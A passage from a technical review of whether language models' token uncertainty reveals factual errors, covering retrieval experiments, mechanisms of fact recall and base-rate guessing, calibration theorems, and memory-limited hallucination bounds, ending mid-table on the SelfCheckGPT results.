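| 501–1,000 | 71 | 29.6 | 39.4 (2.90) | 33.8 (0.89) | 35.2 (1.24) |
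| 1,000–5,000 | 141 | 24.1 | 41.8 (2.81) | 31.2 (1.23) | 31.9 (1.28) |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 25.9 | 42.6 (2.48) | 27.8 (1.37) | 29.6 (1.25) |

Without retrieval, the model was about half as accurate on questions about entities with at most ten mentions as on those about entities with more than 1,000. QuCo-RAG raised accuracy by 10 and 17 percentage points in the two rarest groups. Of the 297 questions in these groups, the model answered 36 correctly without retrieval, 36 with FLARE, 38 with DRAGIN and 74 with QuCo-RAG. Min and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the internal signals to recognize its uncertainty about rare entities.

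The accuracy figures test that explanation imperfectly, because they depend on every part of a retrieval system, including what it searches for. FLARE and DRAGIN did search, about once per question. A simpler system that always searched once, using the question itself as the query, got 49 of the 297 questions right. FLARE and DRAGIN may therefore have failed partly because of their queries.

In the film example, the model invented a director, Igor Maslennikov. DRAGIN detected no uncertainty about him but flagged the mother's name, then searched for "Igor Maslennikov mother". FLARE also detected uncertainty, but it too searched for the invented director.

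QuCo-RAG's advantage isn't specific to rare entities. It gained 17 points over no retrieval for entities with more than 5,000 mentions, and it searched about twice as often as the other systems. With only its initial frequency check, it answered 27.6% of all questions correctly using an average of 0.76 searches per question, compared with 22.8% using 1.27 searches for DRAGIN. This is a fairer comparison of when to search, but the queries still differed because the initial check uses the original question as its query.

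The search counts measure uncertainty more directly than the accuracy figures do. FLARE searched less often for entities with at most ten mentions than for those with more than 5,000, and DRAGIN's search rate barely changed with frequency. If rare entities made the model much more uncertain, both systems should have searched for them more often. But search counts are a crude measure, because they show only how often a score crosses a threshold, and longer answers give it more chances to cross. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct is also post-trained, so the result may not hold for a base model.

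Models do retain some information about how often they have seen an entity. Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B which entity in each of many pairs was more popular, then turned the answers into a ranking. Among the least mentioned entities, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.31 with their counts in the training data, compared with 0.10 for Wikipedia page views. This model was larger and newer than the one in the retrieval tests, and the prompt asked about popularity directly. A model might identify an entity as obscure when asked, yet still produce a peaked distribution when stating a fact about it.

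## What does a model predict when it does not know the entity?

A model that has no information about a person must still assign a probability to every possible next token. Research on how models recall facts suggests that such a model falls back on answers that usually fit the wording of the prompt. The distribution for an unfamiliar name is therefore flat if those answers vary a lot, as birthdays do, but peaked if one answer is nearly always right.

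### How models recall a fact

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a representation, which every layer updates. Each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network to process each token separately. The model computes the scores for the next token from the final representation of the last token in the prompt.

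Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older base models, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Their account has three stages:

1. Early layers enrich the representation of the subject, Beats Music, with many facts about it.
2. Middle layers carry information to the last token of the prompt, starting with the relation ("is owned by") and then the subject.
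3. Late layers extract the one attribute that the relation asks for.

The last two stages overlap, because attention both carries the subject's information and picks out the attribute.

To see the enrichment, the researchers converted the network's internal representations into token probabilities. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off the early feed-forward networks in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%.

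They also found that blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, mostly in earlier layers, reduced it by 35% to 45%. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average when tokens were scored from the subject's representation, so extraction involves considerable selection.

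Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their account covers successful recall but not what happens when the early layers have few facts to add.

### Predictions without facts about the subject

When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is run like a base model, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The completion is a sport even though the name is unfamiliar.

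*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes a mechanism that could produce such guesses. In the base model Pythia-2.8B, several components each add to a token's score. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, respond mainly to the relation. After "is in the country of", they raise the scores of many countries, in nearly the same pattern for every subject. Other heads respond mainly to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes even when these are irrelevant. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball".

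Suppose that the words "plays the sport of" raise the scores of 20 sports equally, far above all other tokens. If the subject adds nothing to these scores, the entropy is 4.32 bits, as with the 20 equally likely professions for John Smith. If the subject adds 6 to the score of "basketball", its probability rises to 0.96 and the entropy falls to 0.46 bits. In this case, not knowing the subject flattens the distribution. But if the wording alone favoured one sport by 6 points, the distribution would be just as peaked for a subject the model does not know.

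Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens, so they did not test unfamiliar subjects directly. Their preliminary results also suggest that in larger models the heads that read the relation depend more on the subject.

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) separated recall from guessing. A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 correct GPT-2 completions from the dataset that Geva and colleagues used, and judged that 510 probably relied on such cues and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized the fact.

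They then sorted GPT-2 XL's predictions by type and repeated the blocking experiment. "Recall" means a correct answer about a popular subject that stays the same across paraphrases, with no obvious cue in the prompt. A "guess" is an answer of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that changes with the wording. The table shows roughly how far the probability of the predicted token fell.

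| Type of prediction | Attention to the subject blocked | Attention to the rest of the prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 15% |
| Guess | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text with no factual answer | 7% | 50% |

Guesses depended less on the subject and more on the other words than recall did. They still depended somewhat on the subject, since even an unknown name contains clues.

Saynova and colleagues also tested invented names, which a model can't have learned facts about. They collected 8,352 cases in which GPT-2 XL ranked the same answer among its top three for at least five paraphrases. Some of these answers probably came from the name, as when a model predicts that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea. Others came from the prompt, as when it completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because the training text often links that city with those words. A stable answer is therefore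 weak evidence of knowledge, though ranking in the top three doesn't show that the distribution was peaked.

Invented names seem to be a reasonable substitute for rare ones. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on nonexistent concepts, found that models treat them much like rare ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3 8B about real but little-known subjects, and 94% of its answers were errors that depended only weakly on the subject.

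### A guess learned from unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a more specific account for models that have gone through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Some of the questions in that dataset ask for facts the model did not learn in pre-training. The model can still lower its loss on them by learning which answers are common for such questions. Kang and colleagues suggest that it later falls back on this "blind guess" for any unfamiliar question:

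P_unf = argmin_P Σ_i L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. L is the loss, and s_i is the target answer or, in reinforcement learning, the reward function. P is a distribution over answers that doesn't depend on the question, and P_unf is the one with the lowest total loss.

They tested this by fine-tuning copies of Llama 2 7B on data that differed only in the labels for unfamiliar examples. For MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, they treated a question as unfamiliar if the pre-trained model gave the correct option a low probability. In one version of the training data, the correct options for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's average predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

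These two guesses have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit. Fine-tuning changed how flat the average prediction was without teaching the model more about the unfamiliar material. However, these are averages over many questions, so the individual distributions may not have had this shape. A model that put 97% on B for half of the questions and 97% on C for the other half would produce nearly the same average as one that was always undecided between B and C.

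One experiment on TriviaQA measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the pre-trained model and counting the wrong ones. A model trained on the true answer to every question made more errors as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on equally many "I don't know" answers, but they were not assigned specifically to unfamiliar questions. It gave that response at about the same rate for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

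Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. With four options, a blind guess earns an average of

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

Guessing is better than declining to answer if the model loses 3 points for declining, as it does for a wrong answer, but worse if there is no penalty for declining. As questions became less familiar, the models trained with the penalty for declining guessed more, and those trained without it declined more.

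These results support the hypothesis for questions that are entirely unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues note that many real questions are partly familiar, but they don't explain precisely what happens with those. They also defined unfamiliarity by the pre-trained model's errors, so some of their unfamiliar questions may have been difficult in other ways, such as in the reasoning they required.

### How flat should the guess be?

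The same reasoning applies to pre-training, where the loss is −log p. Suppose a model can't distinguish between a group of people, and answer a is correct for a share q(a) of them. If the model always gives the distribution p, its average loss is

−Σ q(a) log p(a) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the true shares. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖p) is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Average loss is therefore lowest when p matches the true shares exactly, which gives the base-rate guess. This guess has entropy H(q), so it is flatter when the answers are more varied.

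For example, if one of two answers is correct for 95% of the group, the base-rate guess has an average loss of 0.29 bits. An even split between the two answers would have a loss of 1 bit. Putting 99% on the common answer would have an average loss of 0.35 bits, because it increases the loss in the 5% of cases where the other answer is correct.

The relevant group depends on every clue in the prompt. For an unknown person called Kye Ji-Su, the best guess about citizenship is the distribution among people with similar names, which is probably much more peaked than the distribution among all people.

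The entropy of a base-rate guess depends on the relation. An unknown person's month of birth has 12 possible answers, and if they are equally common the entropy is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. If 95% of unknown Icelandic mayors were born in Iceland and 5% in Denmark, the entropy for a mayor's country of birth is only 0.29 bits, or 0.45 bits if the 5% is spread evenly over ten countries. The table is for a hypothetical model that makes the base-rate guess about 1,000 people for each relation, and a detector that flags any answer with an entropy above 1 bit.

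| | Month of birth | Country of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the guess | 3.58 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Errors with greedy decoding | 917 | 50 |
| Errors with sampling | 917 | 95 |
| Errors flagged | all | none |

The model has equally little information about the entity in both cases, but its prediction for the mayors is usually right. The 50 mayors born in Denmark get exactly the same probabilities as the 950 born in Iceland, so no entropy threshold could separate the wrong predictions from the right ones.

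Within each relation, every answer has the same entropy, so entropy can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the 2,000 greedy answers across relations can hide this. The pooled AUROC is 0.93, but only because entropy identifies the harder relation.

The low error rate for the mayors also assumes that the questions cover typical mayors. If a quiz writer prefers surprising cases and half of the mayors in the quiz were born in Denmark, the model gets half of the questions wrong, even though the entropy of its predictions is still 0.29 bits.

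BERT, an older model that fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token, behaved similarly. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared its answers on LAMA, a standard set of facts, with its answers on a new set that covered the same 41 relations but used each possible answer equally often. On average, the five most common correct answers for a relation covered 48% of the questions in LAMA and only 8% in the new set. The share covered by BERT's five most common predictions changed much less, from 58% to 52%. Its accuracy fell from 30% to 16%.

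Cao and colleagues also hid the subject from BERT, leaving only the wording of the relation. For more than half of the relations, the resulting distribution correlated above 0.6 with BERT's predictions when the subject was included. They call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt sets the distribution and the subject has a moderate influence. BERT is much smaller than current models, so the prompt may have less influence on a model that has learned more facts.

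### Do models learn the base rate?

The derivation identifies the best guess, but training may not produce it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. Since the researchers chose how common each value was, they could calculate the base rate exactly.

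Early in training, the model quickly learned how common each value was, and its loss matched that of guessing from base rates. The loss then stayed at this level for a while, and for longer when there were more people to learn about. Finally, the model began to learn facts about individuals.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. Soon after the model began to learn about individuals, its loss on these unfamiliar people rose above the base-rate level because it had started to make confident but wrong predictions about them. Even so, its distributions for them were flatter on average than those for people in the training data, with higher entropy and a lower top probability.

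This supports a weaker form of the argument from flat distributions. The model's distributions were flatter for unfamiliar people than for familiar ones, but still more peaked than the base rate justified. The training data may have contributed to this overconfidence, because it described the same people repeatedly and so never penalized the model for being overconfident about a new name. Ordinary web text introduces new names all the time, which should discourage overconfidence, though the experiment did not test this.

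### Features that mark an entity as known

Models also have internal signals of whether they recognize an entity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for these signals in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a representation down into a few components out of many thousands. These components, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts.

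The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong, and they discarded the rest. In the middle layers, they found some features that were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four types. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

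To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the representations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, after previously declining to answer about him. These were strong interventions, about twice the size of the representation itself.

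The unknown-entity feature also appears to interfere with recall. Strengthening it reduced later layers' attention to the subject, particularly in the heads that extract attributes. This would make the prediction depend more on the wording of the prompt.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, so the model learns to distinguish known from unknown entities before post-training. But this signal does not always match the entropy of an answer. For an unknown Icelandic mayor, an unknown-entity feature could be active while the distribution for the country of birth stayed peaked. A detector based on that feature would flag both the 50 wrong answers and the 950 correct ones.

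Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism when it acts as an assistant. Features that promote refusal are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it can't find a record of him. When researchers artificially strengthened the known-entity features, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. This evidence comes from a few prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

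A model can also recognize an entity but have learned something false about it. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that extends the work of Ferrando and colleagues to other languages, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Changing the entity-recognition features still affected this wrong answer, which suggests that they track whether the entity is familiar rather than whether what the model has learned about it is correct.

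## Why should a model's probabilities match its chance of being right?

A model with no information about an entity minimizes its average loss by giving each possible answer its base-rate probability. More generally, a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low can reduce its loss by correcting them, so pre-training should leave a base model roughly calibrated. The argument from flat distributions depends on this, because a peak is evidence of truth only if the model is calibrated. But a calibrated model can still state many falsehoods, and its probabilities may not separate them from its true statements.

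### A cheap way to lower the loss

Suppose that on many questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If each question has two possible answers, the average loss is

0.6 × (−log₂ 0.7) + 0.4 × (−log₂ 0.3) = 1.004 bits

Lowering the probability to 60% on all these questions reduces the loss to 0.971 bits. This is a reduction of 0.033 bits per question, achieved without the model learning any new facts. The reduction is the same with more than two answers, as long as the other answers keep their relative proportions.

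One way to make this change is to multiply the top answer's probability by a factor s and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. With s = 9/14, the top answer goes from 0.7 to 0.45, the total becomes 0.75, and 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the average loss (in natural logarithms) is

confidence − accuracy = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1

If the slope is positive, slightly decreasing s would reduce the loss, and if it is negative, slightly increasing s would. The slope is zero only when confidence equals accuracy, so if no such rescaling can reduce a model's loss, the model must be calibrated at that level of confidence. The same holds for every other level.

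### Calibration over meanings

The example treats each answer as a single unit, but a model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". The loss doesn't measure meaning, so it isn't obvious that the total probability of all these versions should be calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain when it should be calibrated and test their explanation.

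Researchers can test a model's calibration by sampling many answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouping those that mean the same thing. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model is right if that group matches the true answer. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where the largest group contains 70% of the answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, however answers are grouped, a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when it is locally loss-optimal. This means it couldn't lower its loss on those questions by adjusting the probability of its largest group based on its confidence. Changing 70% to 60% is one such adjustment.

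The theorem doesn't show that training produces such a model. That claim rests on the assumption that pre-training finds any improvement the network can easily learn, and this assumption has only partial theoretical support. How easy an improvement is to learn depends on what the model can predict about its own answer.

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" (40%), "It's Canberra" (30%) or "It's Sydney" (30%), and each word is one token. The total probability of Canberra is 70%. To lower it to 60% while keeping the ratio between the two Canberra answers the same, the model must lower "Canberra" as the first token from 40% to 34%, which raises "It's" from 60% to 66%, and lower "Canberra" after "It's" from 50% to 39%. The right change to the first token depends on how often "It's" leads to Canberra, which the model has to predict before it has written anything.

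If the model can compute, at each point, how likely it is to end up in the largest group, the adjustment requires only a small extra circuit. The model only has to predict which answer it will probably give, not which answer is correct.

This account leads to three predictions:

1. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
2. Reinforcement learning can break calibration, because it doesn't minimize the −log p loss.
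3. Chain-of-thought can break it too. Here the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and it usually can't foresee the result of a long calculation.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations. The models had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, among others. The researchers used two sets of math problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question. They prompted the models to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought.

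Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were not better calibrated, so a small model can be wrong far more often than a large one and still have probabilities that match its accuracy.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that the training objective matters. The base model and the instruction-tuned version, which was trained with the same loss as pre-training, were both fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimization, a form of preference alignment, was much less well calibrated.

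Base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, but chain-of-thought made them underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer with chain-of-thought was almost always right, even though it made up well under 100% of the samples.

The failures are weaker evidence for the theory than the successes, because the theory predicts calibration under certain conditions but doesn't rule it out elsewhere. In a sharper test, researchers added a small set of trainable weights to base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained them to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers each model would give. On grade-school mathematics, the models that predicted their own answers more accurately were also better calibrated, as the theory predicts. The test covered only one model family and one dataset.

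Image classifiers train on a similar loss, but some of them are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models stop before the loss on new text begins to rise, while developers of classifiers often continue because accuracy is still improving. This fits what Zucchet and colleagues saw in their small models, which became overconfident about unfamiliar people as their loss on those people rose.

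These results are about the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. They don't show that the probability of a single token in a long answer equals the chance that a claim is true.

### Why calibrated models make errors

A calibrated model can be wrong often, and under some conditions it must be. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, proves this in a deliberately simple setting. Each training document states at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the model generates text without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, so the training text gives no clue about which unseen claims are true.

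The proof relies on a classical estimate of how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, then about 20% of new documents from the same source will contain a fact missing from the training text. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

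In symbols, with n training documents and a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small if falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training set is large. The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Facts seen once matter because their number indicates how much the training text left out. The model may still get those particular facts right.

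Calibration here applies to whole statements, not tokens. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated token by token but produce mostly gibberish.

### The general theorem

Kalai and colleagues generalize this result in their paper, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They compare generating statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Their theorem, in its version without prompts, is

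err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **err** is the probability that the model generates an error.
- **V** is the set of valid statements and **E** the set of plausible errors. The bars denote the number of statements in each set.
- **err_iiv** is the model's error rate on an "Is it valid?" test. Half of the test items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are random errors from E. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
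- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof adds up the two kinds of mistake on the test. The model accepts an error only when it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts is at most the total probability it gives them.

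The model also rejects some valid statements. The share that it rejects is within δ of the total probability that it gives to all rejected statements, valid or not. The valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E| to this total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors make up the rest. Adding the two shares gives

2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V| / |E| + δ

which rearranges to the theorem. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half of the test.

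To apply the theorem to birthdays, suppose the training text never gives a person's birthday and a model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the model accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364, which means it rejects them all. It classifies all 364 errors correctly and the valid date incorrectly, so err_iiv is 0.5. Because the model accepts nothing, δ is 0. The theorem then puts the error rate at no less than 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

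A model could answer "I don't know" every time, with that answer counted as valid. If the training text never contains this response, δ rises to 1, and the theorem no longer implies that the model must make errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training could teach a model to decline, although they also argue that common benchmarks discourage this by rewarding guesses.

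### Facts seen once

For arbitrary facts that users ask about in prompts, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the earlier bound. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, each a question with its answer. The singleton rate sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses the smallest |E_c|.

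"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is an approximation for large datasets. The full bound subtracts about 0.5 percentage points because each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and another 11.8 points for a million training examples or 0.5 points for a billion. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least about 8% of birthdays wrong with a million examples and 19% with a billion. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear once), so the bound can't be much higher.

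The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the training text gives the birthdays of 50 celebrities 16 times each and of 200 other people once each, it contains 1,000 birthday statements, and the singleton rate is 20% even though 80% of the people appear only once. The error rate also gives more weight to questions that come up more often.

Giving up calibration doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) return to the setting of Kalai and Vempala and identify a simpler property than calibration that makes hallucination unavoidable. They call it innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Almost any model with some innovation will hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, because it can't distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as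 the model continues to innovate.

### Frequent errors can be easy to detect

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" proves a limit on how rare a calibrated model's errors can be. The theorem doesn't require the model to give false statements the same probabilities as true ones, so uncertainty can still reveal hallucination.

A model that Kalai and Vempala construct for another purpose illustrates this. It memorizes every fact in its training data. If 20% of the training documents state a fact seen only once, the model spreads 80% of its probability evenly over the facts it has seen and 20% evenly over the statements it has not. With 1,000 known facts and 10 million unseen statements, each known fact gets a probability of 0.0008 and each unseen statement gets 0.00000002.

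This model is close to calibrated and hallucinates almost 20% of the time. Any threshold between the two probabilities would still flag every falsehood and none of the memorized facts. It would wrongly flag only the few unseen statements that happen to be true.

When asked for birthdays, a calibrated model could give a celebrity's known birthday a probability near 1 and spread its probability over 365 dates for someone it has no information about. Nearly all its errors would then come from flat distributions. Calibration makes such errors frequent because it prevents the model from withholding probability from unseen statements, but in this idealized case it also means the errors can be detected by how flat the distribution is.

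### An empirical test

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether hallucination rises with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and they varied how often the records repeated.

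As the share of records seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%, and miscalibration also rose. These results are consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration from the share of facts seen once and so can allow a hallucination rate of 50% when that share is 100%.

They then fine-tuned four transformer language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once in the data. These models are small and old, and the researchers created the biographies to fit the theory. The experiment therefore shows that the relationship can hold, but not how much it contributes to errors in a current chatbot.

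Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. In one experiment, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning. The hallucination rate of T5-Small fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. They suggest that the repetition moved probability towards facts the model had learned well, so the model sampled less often from the uncertain tail of its distribution.

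Repeating examples late reduced hallucination in the T5 models but increased it in the GPT-2 models. Early repetition lowered the GPT-2 models' hallucination rates by 8% to 10%. Miscalibration alone therefore doesn't reduce errors. The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to make fewer errors, but some forms of miscalibration could produce more.

### When memory is the limit

Kalai and Vempala's model memorizes all its training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study the opposite problem, in which the training data contains every fact but the model can't store them all exactly. They conclude that the best use of limited memory is to give some falsehoods the same high confidence as facts.

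Their model receives a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is a fact. The facts are a random selection from a much larger set of plausible claims, so the model can't work them out from any pattern. The penalty is −ln x for a fact with score x, and −ln(1 − x) for a falsehood. Guo and Li prove that, when facts are very rare among the claims, exactly one arrangement of scores makes the best use of memory:

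- Every fact gets the same high score, x*.
- A fraction q* of the falsehoods also gets x*.
- All other falsehoods get 0.

The fraction q* depends only on the memory available, which is log₂(1/q*) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, q* is 1/1,024.

A rough analogy is a guest list that records only a ten-bit code for each name. Every guest gets in, but so does any stranger whose name produces a code on the list. The host has no reason to be less sure about the stranger than about a guest, because the list doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart.

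No threshold on the score can remove these errors, because some falsehoods have the same score as the facts. Any threshold must either accept those falsehoods along with the facts or reject them all. Guo and Li also prove a more general limit for any rule that accepts or rejects claims using a fixed amount of memory. Once a rule reaches this limit, it can accept fewer falsehoods only by rejecting more facts.

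In their experiments, small transformers learned to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some of the other strings scored as high as the learned ones, as the theory predicts. The pattern was less clear when the loss gave facts less weight, because the scores spread out instead of clustering. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-2B on random identification numbers and on real book numbers produced similar trade-offs. The fine-tuned model's score distributions required 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses.

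This result and the work of Kalai and colleagues start from different assumptions:

| | Kalai and colleagues | Guo and Li |
|---|---|---|
| What the model lacks | Facts missing from the training text | Memory for facts in the training text |
| True claims it never saw | Exist, and a calibrated model must allow for them | Count as false, or do not exist |
| The model's task | Generate a statement or answer | Score a given claim as fact or not |
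| What forces errors | Calibration | Making the best use of limited memory |
| Can a threshold find the errors? | Yes, in some calibrated models | Not without rejecting all the facts |

A real model can lack both facts and memory. It is unclear how tight the memory limit is in practice. Guo and Li argue that a model with billions of parameters may use little of its memory for arbitrary facts, because learning grammar and other general patterns reduces the loss more. Their models also learned to score claims rather than write text, so the result doesn't directly describe next-token distributions. It does show that a confident error isn't necessarily a sign of bad training.

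Such a model can even be calibrated on its test. With 10 bits per fact and a test in which half of the claims are facts, the score with the lowest loss is 1 / (1 + 1/1,024), or 99.9%, and 99.9% of the claims with that score are facts. But if the test instead draws from all possible claims, and there are a million falsehoods for every fact, about 977 falsehoods get that score for each fact that does. Only about 0.1% of the claims the model scores at 99.9% would then be true.

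### Calibrated on average

Calibration describes a model's answers to a set of questions, not any single answer. A model might give a probability of 70% to each of many answers, half about geography and half about medicine. If it is right on 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the medical ones, it is calibrated on the whole set but overconfident about medicine.

Pre-training should correct some of these imbalances. If the model can tell the two subjects apart, it could lower its loss by adjusting its confidence separately for each. But the benefit is small for subjects that are rare in the training text, and the model can't adjust for a group of questions it can't recognize. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each of their test sets resembles a reasonably large part of the pre-training text. They would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions about common misconceptions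 were chosen because people often get them wrong. The quiz about Icelandic mayors born in Denmark would cause the same problem.

Even when a model is calibrated on a set of questions, its probabilities may not help find its errors. Kalai and Vempala describe a weather forecaster who announces the average yearly chance of rain every day. The forecasts are calibrated but don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Likewise, a model that gives 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

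A second model answers 400 yes-or-no questions. On 100 of them it gives its answer a probability of 90%, and 90 of those answers are right. On the other 300 it gives 50%, and 150 are right. Like the first model, it is calibrated and right 60% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.66 and its average loss is 0.87 bits, compared with 0.97 for the first. Training therefore rewards separating right answers from wrong ones as well as calibration. A model can become calibrated by rescaling its probabilities, but to separate its answers this way it needs information about which are likely to be right.

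## How well does token uncertainty predict factual error in tests?

Token uncertainty predicts factual errors better than chance in most tests. The advantage is largest for short answers to factual questions and small for individual claims in longer text.

### The SelfCheckGPT experiment

Manakul and colleagues tested the argument in the paper that set it out. They took 238 subjects, mostly people, from a dataset of Wikipedia articles and had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each. To avoid very obscure subjects, they used only the longest fifth of the articles. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, marking 40% of all sentences as entirely made up and 33% as partly wrong.

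The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for two tasks. The first is to find every sentence with an error. The second is to find only the made-up sentences, after removing the 32 passages that GPT-3 made up entirely.

| Score | Any error | Made-up sentences in mixed passages |
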